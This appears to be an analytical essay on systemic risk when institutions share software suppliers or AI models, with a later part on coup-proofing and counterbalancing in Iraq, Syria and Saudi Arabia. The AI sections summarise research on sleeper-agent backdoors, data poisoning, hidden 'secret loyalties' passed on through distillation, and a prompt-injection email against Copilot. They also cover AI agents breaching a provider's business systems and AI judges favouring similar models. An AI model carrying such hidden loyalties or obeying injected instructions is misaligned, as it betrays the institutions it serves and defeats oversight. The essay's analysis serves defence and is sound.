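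Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and Oracle joined the two AI companies in supporting a faster switch, according to Paoletto (2026), in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*. Several of them compete to sell cloud services, but a ministry that had divided its files among Amazon, Google and Microsoft could still have had the same weak encryption with all three.

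One remedy is the ability to replace an encryption method quickly. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) calls this agility and considers it a better measure of readiness than faith in any one method. New methods can fail too. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic's researchers used an AI model to weaken HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, which no working system depended on. Switching also can't protect messages that a spy has already recorded and hopes to decrypt later.

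Another remedy is to use two cryptographic methods at once, so that an attacker has to break both. Google's Chrome browser already combines an older method with a post-quantum one to agree on a secret key with many websites. This adds diversity at the layer that has the shared weakness, without requiring a second supplier.

### One attacker, several break-ins

Even suppliers with no parts or flaws in common may not be independent, because the same attacker can target them all. Suppose that in any year there is a 20% chance that a capable attacker tries to capture all three suppliers, and that each attempt has a separate 50% chance of success. Each supplier's yearly risk is still 10%, but all three fall in 20% × 50% × 50% × 50%, or 2.5%, of years. That is 25 times the 0.1% expected if the suppliers were independent.

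Supplier diversity still makes this attacker's work harder, because the attacker has to pay for three break-ins instead of the one that would be enough if all three institutions shared a supplier. If each exploit costs $500,000 to develop, diversity raises the total from $500,000 to $1.5 million, which is a serious obstacle for a criminal gang but not for a large state. If AI cuts the cost to $20,000 per exploit, diversity still triples the total, but only to $60,000, which the gang can afford.

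The time each break-in takes also matters, because an attacker who wants to hold all three suppliers at once has to keep the first break-in secret while working on the others. Suppose each break-in takes three months, and defenders have a 20% chance each month of discovering each one. The attacker must hide in the first supplier for six months and in the second for three, and has only about a 13% chance of avoiding discovery in both. If AI cuts the work to one week per supplier, that chance rises to about 86%.

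AI models have become very good at the technical part of this work. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit flaws better than all but the most skilled humans, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*. The company withheld the model from public release. In September, OpenAI classed the cyber abilities of its Astra model as "critical" and said it would at first offer the strongest ones only to trusted testers, as Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports.

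### The same tools in defenders' hands

More than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon's cloud division and Microsoft, warned in an August 2026 letter that organisations had only months to prepare for attacks that use AI. They were concerned that AI makes advanced attacks cheaper and available to more people (beSpacific, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). They also argued that AI gives defenders new ways to fix weaknesses that have built up over years (Insurance Journal, *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve*, 2026). Many of the signatories sell AI or security products and so benefit if customers act on the warning, but some good evidence supports their argument.

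In the final of the 2025 AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, automated systems searched real open-source software without human help. Ghanem reports that the systems found 54 of the 63 flaws the organisers had planted and produced acceptable patches for 68% of those. They also found 18 genuine, previously unknown flaws and patched 11. The average cost was about $152 per task.

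At that price, a supplier can afford to check its whole product before each release. Checking shared libraries is even better value, because one fix protects every product that contains the library. If defenders do this systematically, the common shock will shrink, and that will help prevent joint compromise more than any other change.

However, finding flaws is easier than getting rid of them. The contest's systems found and fixed about 37 of the 63 planted flaws, and an attacker may need only one of the 26 or so left open. A patch also protects customers only once they install it. Publishing a patch can help attackers, since an AI model can compare the old and new versions of a program to identify the flaw. Customers who wait weeks to install the patch are exposed to anyone who can run such a model.

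An institution with three suppliers has three streams of patches to install. If it installs each patch within a day, an attacker has to find a new flaw in every product. If it falls a month behind on all three, the attacker may be able to break into each product through flaws its supplier has already fixed.

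## AI models as a shared point of compromise

In ordinary software, a patch removes a flaw that somebody has found in the code. An AI model's behavior depends instead on its weights, billions of numbers that training sets automatically, and nobody can yet inspect them to see every way the model might behave.

Institutions also use models for work they never gave to other software:

- A model that gives advice can steer an official's decision without breaking into anything.
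- A model that writes code can leave a flaw in the customer's own programs, and the flaw stays there after the customer changes provider.
- A model that takes actions, such as sending emails or approving payments, does so with the permissions of the department it works for.

Attackers who get into many institutions at once have rarely had enough people to search each one thoroughly. A compromised model would largely remove that limit, because it already reads each institution's documents to do its job.

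Most customers send their questions to copies of a model that the provider runs, so a change to the model can reach all of them at once, and a cautious customer can't delay it as they could an update to installed software.

The *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) noted that there was little research on predicting or preventing single points of failure from shared AI models. The 2026 edition warns that a few models now underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education, so one vulnerability can cause failures in all of them. British financial authorities have similar concerns. *The AI Resilience Gap* predicts that the government will bring major AI and cloud providers under its "critical third parties" regime, which was created to deal with dependence on a few cloud companies.

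*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) distinguishes the failure of one widely used model from the failure of several models at the same time. A second provider is an obvious remedy when one model fails, but it doesn't help if the second provider's model fails too.

### Tampering with training or weights

Anyone who can alter a model's training data or weights can change how it behaves at every institution that uses it. The most worrying result would be a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve one person or group. A model with a secret loyalty to a politician might give a court and an election office good advice for two years, then quietly favour the politician in a disputed election.

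The main evidence that a model can be secretly loyal to someone comes from experiments. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. However, a date is a very simple trigger, and it would be much harder to build a model that could work out what its master wanted in situations nobody had foreseen.

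Tampering may also spread between companies. AI companies train on overlapping parts of the public web, so the same malicious documents could end up in several companies' training data. In 2025 researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 such documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in models of very different sizes. The behaviour they planted was harmless (the models produced gibberish).

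### Intrusion into the provider's systems

The harm an intruder could do depends on which of the provider's systems they reach. With access to stored conversations, they can read customers' secrets, much as the spies with Microsoft's key read customers' email. An intruder who reaches the systems that run the model could change its behaviour for everyone. Stealing the weights would not alter the copies customers use, but the thief could study the model for weaknesses without the provider noticing.

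News broke in October 2026 that Cathedral, a security start-up, had used AI agents to get into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*). Cathedral was looking for flaws under Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find them. *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Washington Post's story, reports that, by Anthropic's account, Cathedral spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software before it got in through a flaw in commercial software that Anthropic and other companies use for administration and sales.

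Cathedral's agents reached meeting notes, salary details and internal chats about advanced models. Anthropic confirmed that the agents had accessed limited parts of its sales, personnel and IT systems, which held some business contacts and basic account records. It said they did not reach customers' messages to its models, the models' replies, the code of its AI systems or the weights. Anthropic's monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day.

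Cathedral described this as a wake-up call for American companies, while Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the risk to national security and breaking the programme's rules. Cathedral sells AI security tools, so it benefits from alarm, and Anthropic has an interest in reassuring its customers. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the report for the Post. He thought the problem was serious and that Anthropic could have managed its outside software better.

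The intrusion shows that a leading AI company can be vulnerable through an ordinary supplier. It does not establish whether an attacker could have gone on from the sales and personnel systems to the model, since Cathedral said it had kept its access to data to a minimum.

### Malicious inputs

An AI model that handles email will read text written by strangers, some of which may be designed to make it act against its user's interests. Copies of the same model tend to respond in the same way, so an input that works at one institution will often work at others with a similar set-up. The attacker still has to send the input to each institution, but an email may be enough.

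In 2025 security researchers disclosed a flaw of this kind in Microsoft's Copilot assistant. A single email could have made Copilot leak information from the recipient's files, even if the recipient clicked nothing. Microsoft fixed the flaw centrally and said it had not affected any customers. As with the stolen key, one supplier could protect all its customers at once, but only because someone had reported the problem to it.

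### Misuse by the provider's own leaders

The people who run an AI provider can order changes to the model, read logs and decide who works on the monitoring that might expose them, all without breaking in. A leader who wanted to misuse the model could therefore reach every customer by giving the model a secret loyalty or simply by changing the instructions it receives before each conversation.

A public case from May 2025 shows how far such a change can reach. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa when users on X asked about unrelated things. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. There is no proof that a leader ordered it. Users noticed the change within hours because it was clumsy. One that only slightly slanted Grok's answers on a few subjects might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

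### Does a second provider give independence?

A second provider protects fairly well against an intrusion or a corrupt leader, since it has its own staff, owners and security. The protection is weaker if both providers use the same outside software, as Cathedral's way into Anthropic suggests they might. Against malicious inputs and poisoned training data, a second provider helps only if its model has different weaknesses. This matters to any institution that uses one model to check another, and to proposals that militaries buy from several AI providers.

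Researchers have mostly studied a related question that is easier to measure, which is whether different models make the same mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at cases where two models both got a question wrong and counted how often they chose the same wrong answer. This leaves out agreement on correct answers, which any two good models will have. They used three sets of data:

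- answers from 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models;
- answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions, from Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford University;
- ratings by 20 models of how well 60 CVs matched 30 job descriptions.

On Helm, each question had three wrong answers, so models that chose among them at random would agree a third of the time. The models agreed 60% of the time. The Hugging Face questions mostly had more options, so chance agreement was 12.7%, but the models agreed 42.3% of the time.

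Models from the same company agreed more often, by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on Helm. The regression also predicts that two models, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would agree about 5 points more often on Hugging Face and 13.5 points more often on Helm. On Helm, choosing two accurate models therefore reduced independence far more than choosing two models from the same company.

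Models from different companies can be even more alike. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. A buyer who used one to check the other would have gained almost nothing, and could have learned this from public test results.

Kim and colleagues also simulated how overlap between models affects people who deal with many institutions. Each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% (0.75²⁰) if the rankings had been independent. Some of those applicants were presumably bad matches for the job, so not all of the rejections were errors.

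### Better models are more alike

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity with a formula that corrects for accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. If their errors were independent, they would both be right 64% of the time and choose the same wrong answer about 1.3% of the time, so they would agree by chance on about 65.3% of questions. If they actually agree on 80%, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. A score of 0 means they are no more alike than independent models of the same accuracy, and 1 means they are identical. The full measure also uses the probability each model assigns to each option.

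Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so questions that are hard for every model probably don't explain the trend.

They also tested models as judges of other models' answers. Each of the nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even after allowing for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% to 41%). An AI auditor may be similarly lenient towards a model that makes the same mistakes.

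Shared training data is one likely reason that AI models fail together. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) explains when this happens. Suppose one case in a thousand is of an unusual type, and several models learn from the same 1,000 examples. There is a 37% chance that the examples include no case of that type (0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times), and then all the models may get it wrong. Cutting that chance to 1% would take about 4,600 examples. Training another model on the same examples won't help. Retraining does help when a mistake comes from random choices made during training, because those choices may differ in another run.

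Other studies also find a lot of overlap. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that a panel of nine leading models from seven families was worth only about two independent judges. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) gave three companies' models 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. That figure overstates how alike the models are, because a surprising event pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction. If two people answered 50% to every question, their errors would have a correlation of 1 even if neither had influenced the other.

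*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 of its models had failed. All 37 chose the same "wrong" answer on one question, and 36 did on six others. In some cases the models agreed because the test was flawed, and their answer wasn't actually wrong.

### A simulated market

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, studied models' actions instead of their exam answers. They gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each model's trades that responded to the gap between the price and the asset's true value. They then measured how closely the remaining parts matched in each of the 21 pairs of models.

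The remainders matched more closely in more capable pairs of models, and coming from the same company made no significant difference. Ross and colleagues report that two capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weak models from the same company.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Each model appears in six pairs, so the 21 pairs are not independent. Given the models listed, at most three pairs can consist of two models from the same company, which is too few to rule out a company effect. Kim and colleagues, who studied hundreds of models, found one.

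The simulation is more useful for showing why adding more models soon stops helping. If N models each have variance σ² in this part of their trades and an average correlation of ρ, then

variance of their average = (1 − ρ)σ² / N + ρσ²

The first term shrinks as N grows, but ρσ² does not. Ross and colleagues measured a variance of 0.021 for a single model and a floor of 0.010 for the average. Averaging even a very large number of these models therefore reduces variance about as much as averaging two independent ones, which is close to what Kohli found for judges.

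Ross and colleagues then ran markets in which models from one family traded alongside random traders. With accurate information, the models pushed prices towards the true value. In another test, every model received comments falsely claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high. Prices in all-AI markets then strayed five to seven times as far from the true value as with random traders alone. The comments misled all three models tested, two from Anthropic and one from Google. Someone who controlled a shared source of news could therefore have moved the market without compromising any provider.

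### Shared mistakes and shared weaknesses

As with the separately written programs, an attacker can't necessarily exploit a mistake that two models share. Two models could also make quite different mistakes in an exam and still both follow the instructions in the same malicious email. Kim, Goel and their colleagues studied wrong answers, so their results don't show that one attack would work on two companies' models.

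Shared mistakes can still help an attacker when one model is supposed to check the other. A fraudster who learns that the finance ministry's model overlooks a certain kind of invoice is more likely to escape detection if the auditor's model overlooks it too. The studies suggest that it may, but someone would have to test this with invoices.

A more direct measure counts how many different attacks it takes to compromise a group of models. In October 2026, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, defined a pool's systemic adversarial robustness as

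fewest distinct attacks that together compromise a chosen share of the pool / number of models in the pool

Take a pool of five models, A to E, and an attacker with three possible attacks:

| Attack | Models it compromises |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C |
| 2 | C and D |
| 3 | D and E |

The attacker needs attacks 1 and 3 to compromise all five models, so the pool's robustness is 2/5, or 0.4. Attack 1 is enough to compromise 60% of the pool, so the robustness at that threshold is 1/5, or 0.2. If every attack worked on only one model, compromising all five would take five attacks, for a score of 1.

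The attacker can break every model in all these cases, but this score measures how much work that takes, which testing each model separately would miss. In an early test on programs that read handwritten digits, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found that a pool of 20 with varied designs and training was harder to attack than a pool of 20 that differed only in their random starting values.

### What models inherit from a shared teacher

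Distillation, a common way to improve a model cheaply by training it on another model's outputs, could undo that variety. The Chinese company DeepSeek used its R1 model to train versions of Qwen and Llama, and other developers have trained open models on text attributed to Anthropic's Claude. Models with different names and original makers can therefore be trained on outputs from the same model.

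Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested a pool of eight models from five developers on 100 harmful requests. They counted a model as compromised if an attack made it give a harmful answer. Before distillation, an attacker needed an average of 5.408 attacks to compromise all eight models. After all eight were trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, the average fell to 4.072, which lowered the pool's robustness from 0.676 to 0.509. Further training on Claude's outputs reduced the average to 3.824. In a pool of six models, mostly from the Qwen family, training on DeepSeek-R1's outputs made little difference, but further training on Claude's outputs reduced the average from 3.072 to 1.728.

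Part of the drop may have come from each model becoming easier to break. But in a pool of ten small models, the models' individual robustness fell by only 5.3%, while their group robustness, meaning the difficulty of breaking 85% of them, fell by 15%. This suggests that their weaknesses had also become more alike. Any extra training might have had some of the same effect, so a stronger test would compare these pools with similar ones in which each model learned from a different teacher.

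The experiments used fairly small open models, and the attackers could often examine the models' inner workings. The numbers may be quite different for the large commercial models that ministries buy. Getting a model to answer a harmful request is also a milder compromise than making it leak files or falsify accounts.

Even after distillation from DeepSeek-R1, breaking all eight models took about four attacks on average, so variety still provided some protection. Breaking half of them took only about 1.5, down from about two before distillation. An attacker who needs to compromise only half the institutions therefore has a much easier task.

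Distillation might also pass on a secret loyalty. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues cite research showing that a student model can pick up traits from its teacher that are invisible in the training text. The effect appeared when teacher and student started from the same base model, so it may not carry over between unrelated models. An institution that wants two independent models should still ask each provider which other models' outputs it trained on.

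### The defence of monoculture

The debate about shared algorithms began with concern about ordinary errors rather than attacks. In 2021 Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed that two firms can each be better off choosing the same, more accurate hiring algorithm, whatever the other firm does. Yet when both choose it, they can hire worse people on average than if each had used its own less accurate algorithm. Separate algorithms provide more information, because one may spot a good candidate the other misses.

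Raghavan has since co-written a defence of monoculture, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026). In response to the common fear that a shared algorithm will shut some people out of every job, Hedden and Raghavan argue that if there are 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people will miss out however many algorithms the firms use. A single algorithm may even make discrimination easier to find, because there is only one ranking to examine.

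Hedden and Raghavan accept that separate algorithms have an advantage in information, but argue that a monoculture can have it too. They propose packaging many algorithms into one ensemble, which might give each candidate the average of the algorithms' scores. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms that shared an ensemble hired better people than firms with separate algorithms, which in turn did better than firms that shared one ordinary algorithm. They admit that building such an ensemble may be impractical, and that its component algorithms would probably make some of the same mistakes.

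This is a good defence for hiring, but much of it fails against an attacker. The number of jobs is fixed, so one candidate's loss is another's gain, whereas an attacker may compromise every institution. Hedden and Raghavan also expect competition to limit the damage, since a firm can profit by finding good candidates that the shared algorithm overlooks. An unnoticed secret loyalty offers firms no similar opportunity for profit.

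The ensemble is the most useful part of the proposal, but how well it resists an attacker depends a lot on how it combines its members' answers. If it takes the highest score any member gives, a rule Hedden and Raghavan consider for one model of hiring, an attacker needs to capture only one member. Averaging the scores is safer, but a captured member can still shift the average by giving extreme scores. With a majority vote of five members, the attacker has to capture three.

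Suppose there are five providers, each with an independent 10% chance of compromise in a year, and many institutions that depend on them:

| Arrangement | At least one institution compromised | All institutions compromised | Average share compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| All use one provider | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| A fifth of them use each provider | about 41% | 0.001% | 10% |
| All use a majority vote of the five | about 0.9% | about 0.9% | about 0.9% |

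The vote is far better than one provider on every count. It is also better than dividing the institutions among the providers, except at preventing the loss of all the institutions together. An attacker who captures three of the five providers controls the vote at every institution, whereas dividing the institutions would leave two-fifths of them safe.

These figures assume that the providers are independent and that the vote counter is honest. The evidence on distillation and shared mistakes gives reason to doubt the first assumption. The second can fail if one company runs the ensemble for every institution, because whoever controls that company can ignore the vote. Even a 1% yearly risk of this would double the chance of losing everything, to about 1.9%. Each institution can avoid this risk by counting the votes itself, on its own computers.

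Voting also needs answers that a computer can compare. Five models can vote on whether to approve a payment, but they will rarely write the same program or give the same legal advice. For that kind of work, an institution would need a judge to decide which answer to trust, and another AI model in that role may favour the answers most like its own.

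## How rulers use independent forces to prevent coups

Many rulers have divided their armed forces to guard against a coup d'état, hoping that plotters can't capture every part, just as a government that buys from several software suppliers hopes that no attacker can capture them all. Edward Luttwak's *Coup d'État: A Practical Handbook*, published in the late 1960s, describes a coup as the infiltration of a small but vital part of the state, which the plotters then use to take control of the rest from the government. A few hundred soldiers who hold the palace and the broadcasting station can win without defeating the other 100,000 if they persuade them that the outcome is settled.

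*Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan 1999) defines coup-proofing as the actions a regime takes to prevent a military coup. Quinlivan wanted to explain why coups had become rare in countries that were once famous for them. Between March 1949 and the end of 1980, plotters attempted 55 coups in Arab states, and about half succeeded. Yet by 1999 Saddam Hussein had been president of Iraq for 20 years and Hafez al-Assad had ruled Syria for almost 29, although both had suffered military defeats.

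Rulers coup-proof in many ways, such as giving key posts to relatives, paying officers well and purging the ones they distrust. Counterbalancing is the form of coup-proofing that divides armed power among forces able to resist one another. It depends on counterweights, armed forces outside the regular military's command that could oppose a coup.

### What makes a counterweight work

A counterweight can be much smaller than the army because, in Quinlivan's account, it only has to be strong enough to fight whatever disloyal troops reach the palace and the other places a plotter must seize. If plotters control 3,000 soldiers near the capital, a loyal guard of 5,000 may be enough, even if the army has another 100,000 soldiers on distant borders.

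The guard also has to be loyal, so rulers often recruit it from their own family, tribe or religious group. This limits its size. A division needs about 10,000 lower-ranking troops, and a community of just over 70,000 people would have to send every man aged 20 to 39 to supply them. Saddam's tribe made up about 0.1% of Iraq's population, or roughly 20,000 people, so he could fill the top posts with kinsmen but could not fill a division.

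A larger minority can staff a larger security force. Assad's Alawite community was about 12% of Syrians. If every Alawite man aged 20 to 39 had joined the security forces, they would have numbered nearly 14 per 1,000 Syrians. The United States has slightly more than two uniformed police officers per 1,000 people, and Northern Ireland needed about 20 members of the security forces per 1,000 during its conflict.

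A force that a ruler keeps to counterbalance the regular military should take its orders from the ruler through a chain of command outside the defence ministry. Otherwise, a plotter who captured the ministry could order the force to stay in its barracks. In Hamilton College's *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic* (2020), Erica De Bruin, a political scientist who has studied counterbalancing around the world, calls this separate chain of command the crucial feature. She adds that the force also needs access to the centres of power that plotters would try to seize.

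Saudi Arabia's regular army recruits heavily from the Hejaz, a western region that the kingdom's founder, Ibn Saud, conquered. The National Guard recruits from tribes that stayed loyal to him when some of his own fighters revolted in 1929. In the 1970s the Saudis decided to station the army in new military cities along the borders and invasion routes. They put one part of the Guard near the eastern oilfields and most of its other large units in tribal areas around the capital. A rebellious army brigade would therefore have to get past the Guard to reach the king.

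Iraq's Republican Guard began as a small force in the capital. After the Baath Party took power in 1968, Saddam filled it with party members from the army and increasingly with men from his home town, Tikrit. When Iraq invaded Iran in 1980, he kept the Guard out of the first attack. He soon needed it to help capture the city of Khorramshahr, but even then he sent one of its units back to protect the regime.

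Quinlivan thinks a counterweight should have the same kind of equipment as regular units, so that officers planning a coup have to take it seriously. By the late 1990s Iraq's Republican Guard had two armoured and three mechanised divisions. The Saudi Guard was lighter, with mechanised and infantry brigades but no armoured ones. In both countries the counterweight's independence came from whose orders its troops would follow, not from different weapons. A Republican Guard tank could be the same model as an army tank.

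### Guarding against the guards

A ruler who relies on one loyal force is vulnerable if its commander turns against him. In June 1973 Nazim Kzar, who ran security for Iraq's ruling party, nearly succeeded in a coup despite poor organisation and little political support. Quinlivan attributes this to Kzar's position as the regime's only security chief. Iraq later created many agencies with overlapping duties, which watched one another as well as the army.

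The Republican Guard caused a slower version of the same problem. It grew from about one brigade in 1980 to seven by 1986. In 1987, fearing defeat by Iran, Saddam decided to expand it further, and it reached 28. There were not enough trusted Tikritis to fill it, so the regime brought in capable soldiers from the army and drafted college students. The Guard became better at fighting Iran but also more like the army it was supposed to guard against. After the 1991 Gulf War, Saddam created a Special Republican Guard, whose duties included protecting the regime from the ordinary Republican Guard.

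In Syria, a counterweight turned on the ruler. After Hafez al-Assad fell ill in late 1983, he began to suspect that his brother Rifaat wanted to replace him. Rifaat commanded the Defence Companies, four brigades that made up the largest force in Damascus. Assad brought in the Special Forces and part of an armoured division to reinforce his Republican Guard, and the two sides faced each other for more than a month. Religious leaders reportedly told their followers to leave Rifaat's units. Rifaat backed down after the brothers met.

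Assad had several forces to use against his brother Rifaat, each with its own commander, and enough of them stayed loyal to block a quick seizure of power. If Syria had had only two forces, Assad would have had only the regular army to use against him. But the loyal forces could block Rifaat only because he had not won over the other commanders beforehand.

### Coordination and resistance

Counterbalancing could stop a coup by making it harder to organise. Officers in one army often meet without arousing suspicion, while commanders of rival forces rarely do. A plotter who needs more units also has to approach more commanders. If each commander has an independent 10% chance of informing the ruler, a plot that needs two commanders has a 19% chance of exposure, and one that needs six has a 47% chance.

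Quinlivan argues that the guard is particularly likely to deter skilled officers from attempting a coup. They assume they may have to fight the guard, and want several times its strength before they try. They also want detailed plans, which means more messages for the security services to intercept. This is one reason the regimes he studied could safely train their officers well.

The other possible mechanism is resistance. Members of a presidential guard have good reason to fear a coup, because the new rulers may demote or disband them. The plotters could promise not to, but the promise is hard to believe when the old ruler might use the guard to fight his way back to power. Some soldiers will therefore resist even if nobody detected the plot in advance.

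If independent forces prevent coups mainly by making it harder for plotters to coordinate, many plots should collapse early, so there should be fewer attempts. If resistance from those forces matters more, officers may still try, but they should fail more often. Plotters who expect resistance might also decide not to try, so fewer attempts could fit either explanation.

### More failures, but not fewer attempts

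De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, used data on security forces in many countries and 16 case studies to test whether independent forces stop coups by giving some soldiers an incentive to resist or by making it harder for plotters to coordinate. She found that coups against rulers with such forces were less likely to succeed, mainly because of the incentive to resist. But having independent forces was not associated with fewer coup attempts, and creating a new one raised the odds of an attempt in the following year.

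De Bruin extended the work in a 2020 book, *How to Prevent Coups d'État*, using data that cover 110 countries over fifty years and draw on more than 2,200 sources (De Bruin 2021, *6+1 Questions*). She included rulers who fell, whereas many earlier studies had looked mostly at rulers who counterbalanced and survived, as all three of Quinlivan's regimes did. Looking mostly at survivors makes it hard to tell whether the counterweights saved them.

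De Bruin closely examined 16 coup attempts, of which 12 failed and four succeeded, according to The Strategy Bridge's review of her book, *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*. She chose these cases to study how counterweights work, so they do not provide an estimate of how often coups fail. In her statistics, the strength of the army was only weakly related to either counterbalancing or coup success, which suggests that it does not alone explain the result.

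Officers keep attempting coups even though they are more likely to fail. De Bruin explains this partly by resentment, since a new guard takes money and status from the army. Timing may also matter, because a new force has few trained soldiers, and officers who expect it to become formidable have a reason to act at once.

The kind of force also seems to matter. New militias and intelligence services raised the risk of a coup attempt in the following year, but presidential guards and militarised police had no statistically significant effect. De Bruin's case studies only partly fit this pattern. Sierra Leone and Cuba built up paramilitary police in the 1960s and 1970s and their rulers survived, while Mali's ruler created a militia and lost power. But Ghana's president, Kwame Nkrumah, created a presidential guard, supposedly a safer choice, and the army overthrew him in 1966.

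Powell (2012), in *Coups and Conflict*, found a similar pattern for 1961 to 2008. He measured counterbalancing in three ways: the number of separate ground forces, the paramilitaries' share of all armed personnel, and an index that combines the number of organisations and the number of people. None had a clear effect on coup attempts, but all three reduced the chance of success. As the number of ground forces rose, the predicted chance of success fell from 77% to 22%.

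Higher spending per soldier did reduce coup attempts. The yearly chance of an attempt fell from 3.3% in a country at the 20th percentile of spending to 1.9% in one at the 80th. It seems that higher spending makes soldiers less willing to rebel, whereas rival forces lower the chance that a coup succeeds once soldiers attempt it.

A ruler cares about both numbers together:

chance of losing power to a coup = chance of an attempt × chance that it succeeds

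Suppose there is a 3% chance of a coup attempt each year. With Powell's figures for few and many ground forces, the annual chance of a successful coup falls from about 2.3% to 0.7%. If the counterweights also doubled the number of attempts, it would still fall, to 1.3%. Attempts would have to rise to three and a half times their original number to cancel the benefit. With his combined index, where the success rate of attempts falls only from 69% to 36%, they would have to rise to 1.9 times. A new force may also provoke the army well before it can protect the ruler, so the first year could be more dangerous than having no guard.

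### Contrary findings

Powell's own results were less consistent than this suggests. In a journal article published the same year, *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état*, he studied 1961 to 2000 and concluded that counterbalancing does deter coups. According to Jin's *Coup-proofing* (2024), the article found that the number of ground forces had no significant effect on either attempts or outcomes, while paramilitary forces reduced both. The dissertation, which covers eight more years, found that ground forces did affect outcomes and that paramilitaries did not clearly affect attempts. Because the results change this much with the sample and the model, the finding is not very secure.

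Böhmelt and Pilster (2015), in *The Impact of Institutional Coup-Proofing on Coup Attempts and Coup Outcomes*, thought researchers might miss how dividing the military affects coups because they assumed that each extra force had the same effect. They proposed a U-shaped relationship in which division reduces the risk of a coup until there are about two equally strong forces, after which more division may raise it again. Their data for 1975 to 1999 supported this for coup attempts but not for coup outcomes, almost the reverse of De Bruin's result.

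The number of "equally strong" forces is not the number of names on a list. A common way to count groups of unequal size is

effective number = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + …)

where each s is one group's share of the total. Two equal forces give 1 / (0.25 + 0.25) = 2. An army with 90% of the troops and a guard with 10% give only about 1.2. Counting brigades in Quinlivan's figures, the Saudi army had nine and the National Guard eight, for an effective number of 1.99. Iraq had 18 regular divisions and six Republican Guard divisions, for an effective number of 1.6. By this rough count, the Saudis were almost exactly at the turning point.

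Böhmelt and Pilster base their argument on collective action and polarisation. Polarisation is greatest between two equal camps, so neither can easily act without the other. A third force reduces polarisation and might also give a plotter a choice of partners. If Böhmelt and Pilster are right, a ruler can have too many independent forces as well as too few.

Holger Albrecht doubts that coup-proofing makes rulers safe. In *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, he examined coups in the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013. Coups became less common over that period, and he agrees that coup-proofing can end a series of coups and give a ruler more time. But a ruler's risk of falling to a coup stayed constant over a long time in office. A constant risk of 3% a year, for example, would give a ruler about a 60% chance of falling within 30 years.

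Coup attempts tended to come either just after a change of ruler or after an excessively long reign had made the ruler a lame duck. They were more likely to succeed when the central military leadership supported them. Albrecht and Eibl (2018) argue that the best protection also depends on who is plotting, because elite officers and lower-ranking combat officers have different motives and abilities. A general may need several units to cooperate, while a captain who plans to storm the palace with one company has much less to coordinate.

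### Why the numbers disagree

Counting a country's independent forces can mislead coup researchers because it ignores how strong each force is. Powell compares Togo and Kenya, which score the same on such a count because each had one paramilitary force able to fight on the ground. Togo's had 750 members and faced an army more than ten times as large. Kenya's was a quarter of the size of the army, and some observers thought it could crush the army by itself. Comparing personnel distinguishes the two countries, but it still leaves out training, weapons and distance from the palace.

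Early records are also poor. For some years *The Military Balance*, a yearbook that many researchers use, left out countries with fewer than 5,000 soldiers, which excluded much of Africa. In one widely used dataset, researchers had estimated about 75% of the values by interpolating from other years.

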